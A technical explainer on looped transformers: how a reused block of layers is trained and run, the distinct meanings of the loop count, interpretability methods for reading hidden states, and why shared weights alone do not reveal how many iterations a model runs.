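# Recovering the Number of Computation Steps in Looped Neural Networks

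## Looped networks and the different meanings of "number of steps"

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one group of layers several times to its own internal state before it produces an output. An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, runs each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Looping makes a network deeper without adding weights, though each extra pass requires more computation. Researchers also call looped networks recurrent-depth models, and they call the reuse of weights at several depths weight tying.

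Anyone with the weights of an ordinary transformer can count its layers. In a looped transformer, that count gives only the size of the repeated group. The number of repetitions may be stored elsewhere, such as in a settings file or the program that runs the model. Whether an observer can work out from the trained weights how many passes the network makes, and what each pass does, depends on what "number of steps" means. The phrase has at least four meanings.

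### What a layer does

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining the inner workings of models to non-experts. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. The vectors at a given depth, one per token, make up the hidden state. The sequence of revisions at a single token position is the residual stream.

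A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. If X is the hidden state with one row per token, attention computes, in the notation of Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*,

Attn(X) = softmax( X W_Q W_K^T X^T / √d ) X W_V

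where W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices and d is the number of columns in each. Multiplying a token's row by W_Q gives its query, and multiplying by W_K gives its key. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives the average of the values X W_V under those weights. In a language model that writes from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

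The layer adds this result to the hidden state and does the same with the output of the MLP:

X' = X + Attn(X), and then X'' = X' + MLP(X')

Real models normalize the vectors to keep them from growing too large. The word "residual" refers to the addition. Each part adds a change to the stream, and whatever it doesn't change passes through to the next layer. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

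Many papers call the pair of attention and MLP a "transformer block". Here, "layer" means that pair, and "block" means the whole group of layers that a loop repeats.

### What changes when a block repeats

In an untied stack every layer is a different function. Layer number ℓ computes h(ℓ) = g_ℓ(h(ℓ−1)), and each g_ℓ brings its own weights. In a looped model a single function f, consisting of L layers, takes its own output as its next input:

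h(t+1) = f(h(t))

An iteration is one application of f. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses L × T for a model whose block has L layers and runs for T iterations, and calls the product LT the effective depth. A 4 × 8 model and an untied stack of 32 layers have the same effective depth, and both evaluate 32 layers for every input. Blayney and colleagues call each layer evaluation a virtual layer.

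The untied model has 25.72 million parameters, about eight times the 3.22 million that Sesodia and colleagues report for the 4 × 8 model. Both use vectors of width 256 and an MLP of inner width 704, so each layer has 803,328 parameters: four 256 by 256 attention matrices (262,144), three 256 by 704 MLP matrices (540,672) and 512 normalization scales. The untied model has 32 distinct layers, while the 4 × 8 model has four, which hold 3.21 million parameters. The rest of the 4 × 8 model's parameters are in the token embeddings, the output head and a few small extras. These extras include an iteration embedding, a learned vector for each of the eight iterations that the model adds to the hidden state before that iteration begins. Iteration embeddings are an example of per-step parameters, small sets of weights that a model uses at only one iteration and that a pure loop does not have.

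The saving is only in storage. The 4 × 8 model and the untied 32-layer model each took about 329 minutes to train on the same hardware. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language-model architectures, points out that memory use during text generation doesn't shrink by default either. A model caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. The second pass through a layer starts from a different hidden state than the first, so it produces different keys and values, which need their own space in the cache.

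*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full-stack looping, where the output of the last layer goes back to the first, from middle-stack looping, where only a central group of layers repeats. The untied layers that run once before the loop are called the prelude, and those that run once after it are called the coda. Raschka counts layer evaluations in the general case as the layers before the loop, plus the layers in the loop times the number of passes, plus the layers after it. Nanbeige 4.2, an open model from 2026, sends its input through all 22 of its layers twice, for a total of 44 layer evaluations.

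Recurrent neural networks, an older design, also reuse their weights, but along the text. They apply the same function to each word in turn and carry a hidden state forward. A looped transformer reuses its weights along the depth, passing all the tokens of a prompt through a block together and then through the same block again.

### From Universal Transformers to Ouro

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces one root of the idea to Adaptive Computation Time, a method that Alex Graves proposed in 2016 to let a recurrent network learn how much computation to spend on each input. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, joined this method to the transformer. Their model revises every position with one shared function, receives a signal for the current step number, and can stop at different steps for different positions. On question-answering tasks it ran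 for 2.3 steps on average where the answer rested on one supporting fact, 3.1 where it rested on two and 3.8 where it rested on three. A year later Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, used weight tying mainly to save memory. Their 24-layer model had 18 million parameters against 334 million for BERT-large, a standard language model of the same depth and width, though part of the saving came from smaller token embeddings. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, went to the other extreme and asked what happens if the loop never stops. The tied networks they studied tended toward a fixed point, a hidden state that f maps to itself, and so they replaced the loop with a numerical solver that looks for this state directly. The number of steps in such a model belongs to the solver and its tolerance, and the weights do not determine it. (Lan and colleagues saw no such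 settling in ALBERT: its hidden states kept oscillating through all 24 layers.)

The idea returned in 2025 at the scale of modern language models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) presented Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two prelude layers, a looped block of four layers, and two coda layers. At 32 iterations, these eight layers unroll into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Later that year, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced Ouro, which has 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions and runs its full stack of layers up to four times. Both teams published their weights, and most studies of the internals of large looped models have used one of these two. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model also uses recurrent depth, but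 OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Four counts

Suppose a team trains a looped model to follow paths through a graph, always running the block 8 times during training. A user later sets the loop to 12 iterations and gives the model a 5-hop path. The first iteration locates the starting point, and each of the next five completes one hop. The correct answer is in place after iteration 6, and iterations 7 to 12 leave it unchanged. How many steps does this model take?

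| Count | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| T_run, the run-time loop count | iterations executed when someone uses the model | 12 |
| T_train, the training loop count | iterations executed during training | 8 |
| H, the task steps | sequential operations that a solution to the problem needs | 5 |
| T_use, the useful iterations | iterations after which further ones no longer change the answer | 6 |

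A person who reads the user's settings will count 12 steps, a member of the training team will count 8, someone who looks at the problem will count 5, and someone who watches the answer will count 6. All of them are right, so a claim to have "found the number of steps" means little unless it is clear which number was found. The last two counts are related by the speed v, the number of task steps the model completes per iteration. Here v is 1 during the walk itself and averages 5/6 if the first iteration is included.

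Real models behave much like this made-up example. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block on walks of eight hops (H = 8) with only six iterations (T_train = 6), then let it run for up to sixteen (T_run = 16). The model completed the eight hops at an uneven pace and then stayed at the answer. When they trained with eight iterations, one recorded trajectory moved mainly one node per iteration and another mainly two. H and T_train together therefore did not determine T_use.

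These counts are not always single numbers. Geiping and colleagues drew the iteration count at random during training, so T_train for Huginn is a distribution with a mean of about 32. A model with a halting mechanism, like that of Dehghani and colleagues, can have a different T_run for every token. T_use depends on both the model and the input, and it concerns only the answer. The hidden state may still be changing after the answer has stopped changing.

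H depends on the method of solution. Sesodia and colleagues use a ring of 16 nodes and ask which node lies up to 15 hops ahead. On this ring, 15 hops forward end at the same node as one hop backward, so a model that could walk in both directions would never need more than 8 steps. We therefore have to know, or assume, which procedure the network follows before we can give H a value.

### Three ways to read a hidden state

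The iterations inside a loop produce no text, so an observer has to use the hidden state to find out what happened at iteration 3. *PatchLens* sorts the available techniques into observational ones, such as linear probes and the logit lens, which read the state without changing it, and interventional ones, such as activation patching, which change the state and measure the effect on the output.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained separately from the model to predict some fact from the hidden state, such as the node that a walk has reached after three hops. High accuracy alone proves little, since the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that the probe can only memorize. They call the difference between the two accuracies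 selectivity. In their test on parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have reached most of its score on the real labels by memorizing. Sesodia and colleagues use shuffled labels as their control, and count a node as decodable when the probe scores at least 0.5 higher on real labels than on shuffled ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

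The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, needs no training. The researcher passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own final normalization and output head. In a looped model, this shows what the model would have written if it had stopped after iteration t. At the last iteration, the lens gives the model's actual output by construction. It can miss information in the hidden state, however, because the output head responds only to information in the form it was trained on. In a 4 × 8 model from Sesodia and colleagues, the head gave a node at most 10% probability once the walk had passed it, but a probe could still find that node in the hidden state for about two more iterations.

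Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe or lens finds. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the hidden state from one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver) at a chosen iteration, and lets the receiver finish. In an example from Sesodia and colleagues, the receiver starts at node 3 and would answer 9 after four hops. The donor walks the same ring from node 0. If the donor's state replaces the receiver's after iteration 2, at the positions where the model forms its answer, the receiver completes the donor's walk and answers 7. The copied state must therefore have contained the donor's current position, and the remaining iterations must have continued from it.

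### What an observer could hope to recover

The four counts leave different evidence. T_train was used during training, so it could in principle have affected the weights. A user can choose T_run after training, and that choice cannot have affected the weights. H depends on both the problem and the model's method, and T_use can be observed only when the model runs on some input.

An observer can therefore examine the stored parameters, especially any per-step parameters; the hidden states during a run; the model's progress on tasks with known intermediate answers; and the point at which further iterations no longer matter. All but the stored parameters require running the model, and measuring progress also requires a task like the ring of nodes, where the correct position after every hop is known in advance. Ordinary text has no such known intermediate answers, as Sesodia and colleagues note,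 and the weights of most commercial models are closed. The remaining questions are which of the four counts each kind of evidence can establish, and how much of that evidence is available when a language model processes ordinary text.

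## How a reused block is trained and what another iteration adds

How much the loop count used in training affects the weights depends on how the developers set that count and what they add to the network to make a repeated block trainable.

### One gradient from many visits

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (a measure of the model's error) changes as that weight changes. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight in a looped block acts at every iteration, rather than at a single depth as in an untied stack, so its gradient has to account for its effect at every iteration.

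To derive that gradient, give each iteration its own copy of the block's weights θ, so that h(t) = f(h(t−1); θ_t). Let J_s be the derivative of h(s) with respect to h(s−1), which describes how a small change in the hidden state passes through iteration s. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss ℓ for copy number t:

g_t = (∂h(t)/∂θ_t)^T J_(t+1)^T ⋯ J_T^T ∂ℓ/∂h(T)

From right to left, the formula takes the error at the output, carries it back through the later iterations to iteration t, and converts it into a gradient for the weights there. In the real network all T copies are the same θ. A change in θ changes every copy at once, so the effects add up:

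dℓ/dθ = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T

Only this sum reaches the optimizer, the part of the training program that changes the weights.

*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the sum can destabilize training. Many visits contribute to one update, and on the next run they all use the updated weights. Suppose a block multiplies its input by a single weight w and runs three times from h(0) = 1 with w = 1, so that its output is w³. Suppose also that the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the output rises. Each visit contributes 1 to the gradient's magnitude, so a step with learning rate η raises w by 3η. All three visits then use the larger w, and the output rises by about 9η. With three separate weights, each would rise by η and the output by only about 3η. For T iterations, the tied update changes the output about T times as much as the untied one.

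This is the worst case, in which all the visits pull the weight the same way. If their gradients point in unrelated directions they largely cancel, and the loop behaves much like an untied stack. Li and colleagues measure the agreement with a coefficient κ that can't exceed T. They then adapt DeepNorm, an earlier recipe for training very deep untied transformers, which computes each half-layer as

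x' = Norm(αx + g(x))

Here g is the attention or the MLP, α enlarges the incoming state relative to what g adds, and β shrinks some of g's weights at the start of training. For an effective depth of N layers, an untied model stays stable if 2N(β/α)² remains bounded as N grows. The looped model needs 2Nκ(β/α)² to remain bounded. DeepNorm sets α = (2N)^(1/4) and β = (8N)^(−1/4). If κ grows in proportion to T, the exponents have to change to 1/2 for α and −1/2 for β. In a 4 × 8 model, where N is 32, this raises α from 2.8 to 8 and lowers β from 0.25 to 0.0625. On language models of the size of GPT-2 small and medium, the new rule made almost no difference with one iteration and lowered the loss with more than one.

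The rule also gives a clue to the loop count, because α stays in the model's arithmetic after training. An observer who knows the rule and finds α = 8 in a model with a four-layer block can solve 2 × 4 × T = 64 to get T = 8. But α is a constant that the developers set, not a value learned in training.

### Injection and normalization

Repetition can also make the hidden state itself grow out of control, or wash out the original text. The design of Huginn deals with both problems. In the notation used here, Geiping and colleagues compute

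e = P(x)
h(0) = random noise
h(t) = R(e, h(t−1)) for t = 1, …, T
p = C(h(T))

where P is the prelude, R the looped block and C the coda. The prelude converts the tokens x into vectors e, and the coda converts the last state into next-token probabilities p. Feeding e into every iteration is called input injection. Since the loop starts from noise, everything it has about the text comes through e. Geiping and colleagues chose this combination because earlier work had found that it steers the loop toward a final state that doesn't depend on the starting point.

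Huginn concatenates h and e into 10,560 numbers per token, and a learned matrix reduces them to the model's width of 5,280. Adding e to h instead worked equally well in smaller models but less well at full scale. Zhu and colleagues' Ouro loops the full stack and has no input injection.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace the runaway growth to the injection step. They rewrite one iteration as

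h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + (everything the attention and MLP layers add)

With simple addition, A leaves the old state at its full size. With Huginn's method, A is part of the learned matrix and nothing limits it. If A stretched the state by 10% per iteration in some direction, 32 iterations would stretch it by a factor of 21. The training runs that failed had learned an A with a spectral radius of one or more. Prairie and colleagues therefore restrict A to a diagonal matrix with entries between zero and one. Their model trained successfully at all five learning rates (step sizes) they tried, up to 0.001, while the unrestricted design trained successfully only at the lowest, 0.0002.

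Geiping and colleagues had relied on normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Many transformers normalize only what goes into the attention and the MLP, so the residual stream itself can keep growing. Huginn normalizes the stream as well, after each addition:

x̂ = n₂(x + Attn(n₁(x))), and then x' = n₄(x̂ + MLP(n₃(x̂)))

It normalizes once more at the end of the block, so the state has a standard size after every iteration. Almost any arrangement worked at small scale, but the large model needed this one. This arrangement helped only a little in the tests by Prairie and colleagues, where the normalized design also trained at a learning rate of 0.0004 but failed at the three higher rates.

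### Setting the training loop count

The simplest choice is to run the same number of iterations at every training step. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, compared this with two random schedules. His main model has six layers and 67.6 million parameters, and each layer repeats a set number of times before the next one begins. From the second pass on, learned gates between 0 and 1 scale what the attention and MLP add. A repeated pass acts as a full layer when the gates are near 1 and is nearly skipped when they are near 0. The table gives the loss on held-out text in nats. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

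| Passes in training | Run with 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | – |
| random, 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| random, 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

An ordinary six-layer model scored 2.951. The model that always made two passes in training is good at two and clearly worse at any other number, because training tuned its weights to two passes. An observer who can run the model at several settings will find the training number at the lowest point of the curve. Training with random numbers of passes flattens the curve. The 1-to-6 model's score varies by only 0.016 nats between two and six passes, so its best score, at four, is weak evidence of how it was trained.

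The gates are stored numbers, so they can be read without running the model. When training always used two passes, the average of the attention and MLP gates rose from about 0.25 in the first layer to 0.98 in the fifth. When training used a random 1 to 6 passes, every gate ended up between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. Kolokolov's explanation is that a model that sometimes has to produce its output after one pass must do most of the computation in that pass, leaving only small corrections for the others. With a random 2 to 4 passes, the averages were within 0.15 of those from the fixed schedule. The gates therefore suggest whether training included single passes, but they can't distinguish "always 2" from "2 to 4". The first inference is also somewhat uncertain, because the two random schedules differ in their maximum number of passes as well as their minimum.

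Huginn's counts vary far more widely. At each training step, the program draws a number τ from a normal distribution with mean log(r) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2. It then draws the iteration count from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ and adds one, so the average is r + 1. Most draws fall below the average and a few lie far above it. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients from the output backwards, normally has to keep the intermediate results of every iteration in memory, so the rare long runs would determine how much memory the whole project needs. Geiping and colleagues avoid this by going back through only the last eight iterations, which means keeping the last eight terms of the sum above and dropping the rest. On a run of 32 iterations, the first 24 shape the state that the last eight receive but add nothing directly to the block's gradient. The prelude is still trained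 at every training step, since e enters each of those eight iterations.

A random count removes the dependence only within the range of counts drawn often during training. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Huginn scored 34.9% with one iteration, 49.1% with four, 65.1% with eight, 69.5% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. It also matters whether texts in a batch share a count. Earlier looped models used one count for the whole batch, while Prairie and colleagues drew a separate count for each text. For a 140-million-parameter model, this cut the loss with one iteration from 8.99 to 3.38 nats and left the loss with eight almost unchanged, at 2.98 compared with 2.97.

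Developers can also let the model determine how many steps to run. In Adaptive Computation Time, Graves's method from 2016, a small unit produces a halting score after every step. The network stops once the scores add up to nearly one, and a penalty on the number of steps discourages long runs.

Ouro has an exit gate, a single linear layer that turns the hidden state after iteration t into an exit probability λ_t. The probability of leaving at exactly iteration t is

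p_t = λ_t (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) ⋯ (1 − λ_(t−1))

and the last iteration takes whatever probability remains. The user picks a threshold q, and the model stops at the first iteration where the running total of p_t reaches q. Suppose that the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three of four iterations. The running totals are then 0.10, 0.37, 0.75 and 1. With q = 0.3 the model stops after iteration 2, with q = 0.5 after iteration 3, and with q = 0.9 after iteration 4.

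To train the gate, Zhu and colleagues compute a loss ℓ_t from the model's prediction after each iteration and minimize the average of these losses, weighted by the exit probabilities p_t. Later iterations usually predict better, so the gate shifts probability toward them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, so the gate assigns them still more probability, until the model always runs to the end. To prevent this, they subtract from the weighted average a multiple of the entropy of p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the four exits.

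A second training stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate, based on whether another iteration helped. If an iteration lowered the loss on a token by I nats, the gate's target for continuing is σ(50(I − 0.005)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 nats gives a target of 0.99. No improvement gives 0.44, which only slightly favors stopping, so when the model stops depends heavily on how the probabilities accumulate and on q.

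In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) use trial and error instead. Their stopping head assigns a probability to each possible iteration count. The training program draws one count, computes the loss after that many iterations, and makes that count more likely if the loss was lower than the recent average. At test time the model uses the most probable count.

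A stopping head gives more direct evidence of the iteration count than a fixed or random schedule does, because the weights contain a rule that assigns a count to each input. An observer still has to run the model on an input to apply the rule. For Ouro, the observer also needs q, which the user sets and which is not stored in the weights.

### What looping buys

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a block of k layers looped L times with an untied stack of kL layers, which does the same amount of computation, and with the k layers run only once. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer run once scored 0%, one layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%, and an untied 12-layer model scored 100%. On small synthetic algebra problems, one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2%, while one layer run once scored 24.5%. Depth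 evidently matters much more than separate weights on these tasks.

The results on language are less clear-cut. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, using a 24-layer model with one billion parameters as the baseline. In the table below, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The other columns are average scores in percent. Closed-book questions test memorized facts, open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and "reasoning primitives" are artificial exercises that require no outside knowledge.

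| Layers × iterations | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

Looping 12 layers twice closes about a third of the gap between a 12-layer and a 24-layer model in perplexity and on closed-book questions, and more than half of it on open-book questions. On math problems and reasoning primitives, the looped model outperforms the 24-layer model. Zhu and colleagues found a similar split in controlled experiments. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were better at combining facts.

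Saunshi and colleagues ran the first four and last four of the 12 layers once, as a prelude and coda, and looped the middle four layers four times. This raised the closed-book score to 11.0, almost level with the 24-layer model, but lowered the math score to 28.3.

Accuracy in these experiments grew roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of the iterations improved it by about the same amount. Saunshi and colleagues compare this with chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers and tends to do better with longer reasoning. They prove that a looped model can reproduce this process internally. If an ordinary transformer generates m tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer with a few more layers and attention heads and somewhat wider vectors that reaches the same result in m iterations when given the input followed by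 m blank tokens.

The construction fills in one blank per iteration. Every position stores a count of the iterations so far, which the MLP compares with the position's place in the sequence. The MLP lets the current blank and the positions after it update, and resets earlier positions to their values at the start of the iteration so that finished results stay fixed. Attention then copies the new result one place to the right, where it serves as the next input, just as a language model takes its last generated token as input. Finally, the MLP converts the raw output into the vector of a single token, since ordinary chain of thought passes on a chosen token rather than a probability distribution.

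The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. One iteration also doesn't generally equal one step of reasoning. In another task from the same study, the model reads a string of letters, finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this for 32 hops. One layer looped six times got 99.5% right, averaging more than five hops per iteration, so the number of useful iterations would greatly understate the number of steps. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a one-layer loop can do p hops in about log₂(p) + 2 iterations. The block can first work out where two hops lead from every position, then combine those results into four hops, then eight, and so on.

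Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the value of an iteration. They trained 116 language models, all with an effective depth of 20 layers, whose looped block ran one, two, four or eight times. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = E + a (N_once + T^φ N_rec)^(−c) + b D^(−d)

N_once is the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, N_rec the number in the looped block, T the number of iterations and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The one of interest, φ, would be 1 if a block that runs T times were equivalent to T separate blocks, and 0 if repetition added nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

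Their four-iteration model has 410 million parameters in eight layers of roughly 50 million each: two prelude layers, a looped block of four and two coda layers. Four iterations multiply the looped block's effective size by 4^0.46, or about 1.9, so the model performs like one with 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters. Training it takes as much compute as training a model with 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 separate layers, or one billion parameters.

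The exponent φ rose to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the residual stream between iterations and mix them. At that value, four iterations of one block are equivalent to about 2.5 separate blocks. Schwethelm and colleagues did not add hyperconnections to the unlooped model, and doing so might shrink the gain. Backpropagating through only the later half of the iterations lowered φ to 0.38. The loss still improved, because each training step took less computation and the savings went to more data and larger models. Huginn's training also truncates backpropagation, so its iterations may contribute less than they would have with full backpropagation, but nobody has measured φ for Huginn.

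Kolokolov likewise found that looping three layers twice recovered 35% of the benefit of three additional layers, and looping six layers twice recovered 24% of the benefit of six more. For predicting ordinary text, separate layers are the better use of computation. The case for looping is that it saves memory and helps with reasoning tasks. The models of Schwethelm and colleagues were too small to score meaningfully on reasoning tasks, so their exponent doesn't contradict the advantage that Saunshi and colleagues found there.

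### Running past the training loop count

Setting T_run higher than any value used in training rarely helps on ordinary text. Kolokolov's fixed model was 0.83 nats worse at six passes than at two, and his 2-to-4 model was 0.038 nats worse at eight passes than at three. Random training therefore made the extra passes nearly harmless but not useful. Prairie and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of more iterations at run time decays exponentially toward a floor.

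Extra iterations can help when a longer input needs more steps of the same kind. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that can be solved by repeating one simple operation a number of times that depends on the input length n. One such task is parity, which is determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each iteration shifts the string one place to the right and flips the running result if the bit that arrives at the answer position is a one. For the string 1011, the running result goes 1, 0, 0, 1, so the answer is "odd". With this kind of method, parity and copying take n iterations, and adding two n-digit binary numbers takes n + 1.

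Fan and colleagues ran the block for the required number of iterations on each training example and supervised only the final answer, not the intermediate results. At test time they used more iterations for longer inputs, and the looped models handled unseen lengths better than the other methods tested. However, training required knowing the number of steps for every input. T_train here is a function of the input's length, and the block ideally learns one step of the solution procedure that is equally valid at every iteration.

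Whether a given training run learns such a step is partly luck. Kuo and colleagues trained the same architecture on binary addition with numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested it on 20 to 60. They counted an answer as correct if any iteration up to n + 2 produced it, so choosing the wrong stopping point could not lower a model's score. With the same training recipe, some runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths and others failed almost at once. The standard deviation between runs in accuracy on the long inputs was 8.7 percentage points when training always used 20 iterations and 12.2 when it used n. Two ordinary transformers, with 3 and 60 layers, consistently failed, and their accuracy varied by less than one point.

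Kuo and colleagues blame the rigid link between input length and iteration count. When they drew the training count at random from within five of n, the runs became more alike and each model was correct over a wider range of counts. Widening the range to ten on either side lowered typical accuracy again. Models with the learned stopping head had the highest accuracy and the smallest spread on three of four tasks, including addition. But these models can also consistently learn a procedure that fails on longer inputs, so an answer that stays the same over many iterations is not necessarily correct.

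## Why fully tied weights do not contain the loop count

A looped model is fully tied if every iteration uses the same weights and no parameter is specific to one iteration. The models of Sesodia and colleagues are almost fully tied, but each iteration has its own embedding. A fully tied model's file is the same no matter how many iterations the program runs.

### One file, many functions

Let f^T stand for the block f applied T times in a row. With P and C again as the prelude and coda, the model computes, for an input x,

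F_T(x) = C(f^T(P(x)))

The stored weights fix P, f and C but not T. They therefore define a family of functions F_1, F_2, F_3 and so on, and whoever runs the model has to choose one. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) defines a looped transformer as a loop unit with shared weights, an embedding and an output head, "together with a loop count", where the shared parameters do not depend on that count.

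Therefore, no method can read T_run from the weights. If one user runs a file with four iterations and another runs the same file with eight, a method whose only input is the file returns the same number for both users and is wrong for at least one of them.

This proof doesn't cover T_train, because the training schedule can leave traces in the weights, as it did in the gates of Kolokolov's models. But these traces can't always identify T_train. If a block reaches the perfect answer by iteration 6 on every training example and then holds it, its loss is as low as possible after both 8 and 12 iterations, so training at either count would leave its weights unchanged.

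Zhou and Lu also construct a network whose learned weights stay the same for every permitted loop count T, while only the settings around them change. The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per iteration, so each generated token gives the result of T steps. In their worked example, the machine keeps a queue of seven symbols and the loop runs three times per token, which requires an attention window of w = 3 positions. Because 7 = T(w − 1) + 1, the same queue would need a window of four with T = 2 and of seven with T = 1. An observer who knew the machine could work out T from the window, or from the output, since the tokens show the machine's state only at every third step. Neither the window nor the output is part of the learned weights. Zhou and Lu built this network by hand and don't claim that training would find it.

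### Finding T when the block is known

An observer who has the weights can compute f. If the observer also has an input and the hidden state at the end of the loop, they can often find T by applying f repeatedly until the result matches that state and counting the applications.

For example, a block might multiply a single number by 0.5. If the whole loop multiplied its input by 1/256, the block ran 8 times, because only the eighth power of 0.5 equals 1/256.

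A block that moves one node at a time along a ring of 16 nodes returns to the start after 16 moves, so T and T + 16 always give the same result. A loop that ends 5 nodes ahead may have run 5, 21 or 37 times, for example. Other inputs can narrow down the count. Suppose the same block also moves one node at a time along a ring of 15 nodes. A loop that ends 4 nodes ahead on the larger ring and 5 nodes ahead on the smaller one ran 20 times, or 20 plus a multiple of 240, such as 260.

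More inputs don't help recover the loop count T when the block is contracting, because it pulls every state toward the same fixed point. For example, if a block halves its input and adds 1, the states starting from 0 are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and the distance from the fixed point, 2, halves each time. In exact arithmetic, T could still be calculated from this distance, which equals 2^(1−T). But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the state rounds to exactly 2 at iteration 25, so every T from 25 upward gives the same result. If the observer sees only two decimals, this happens from T = 9 upward.

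With a known block, two counts can produce the same hidden state only if the states have begun to repeat. If the state after s iterations equals the state after t, then everything after t repeats what came after s. The states go round a cycle forever, and a fixed point is just a cycle of length one. (An observer who sees only the answer has a harder task, because the coda can turn different hidden states into the same answer.)

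A fixed point also limits what experiments on single iterations can show. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once a state has stopped changing, skipping further iterations does not change the output. The result of such a test therefore does not constrain how many earlier iterations did useful work.

### Finding the block and T together

Users of a commercial model usually see only its inputs and outputs. In the multiplication example, they would know that the whole loop multiplies by 1/256 but not what the block does. The block could multiply by 0.5 and run 8 times, or multiply by 0.25 and run 4 times. Any loop count T is possible, because a block that multiplies by 256^(−1/T) gives the same result after T iterations. This multiplier is about 0.157 for three iterations and 0.707 for sixteen.

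This ambiguity exists for any block, since

f⁸ = (f²)⁴ = (f⁴)²

A block of four layers that runs eight times computes the same function as an eight-layer block, made of two copies of those four layers, that runs four times. An untied stack of 32 layers that repeats the same four layers eight times also computes it. All of these networks do the same arithmetic in the same order, so their outputs cannot be used to tell them apart. Knowing that the block has only four layers would help, because four layers may be unable to do what eight can, but the developers of a closed model may not publish that number either.

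Inputs and outputs can still rule out some counts. A function f is an iterative root of g if applying f some fixed number of times gives g, and not every g has such a root. Bhat and Gopalakrishna (2021), in *Iterative square roots of functions*, show that a one-to-one map can equal another map applied twice only if it has an even number of cycles of each even length. Suppose the whole loop moves one node along a single ring of 16. That is one cycle of length 16, so no block can produce it in two iterations. Applying a block twice splits each of its even-length cycles into two cycles of half the length, because moving two nodes at a time around a ring never leads from an odd-numbered node to an even-numbered one. A cycle of 16 could therefore come only from splitting a cycle of 32, which would produce two cycles of 16.

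The same reasoning excludes every even T. For example, six iterations of f are two applications of f³. Odd counts remain possible. A block that moves 11 nodes per iteration moves 33 nodes in three iterations, which is twice around the ring and one node further.

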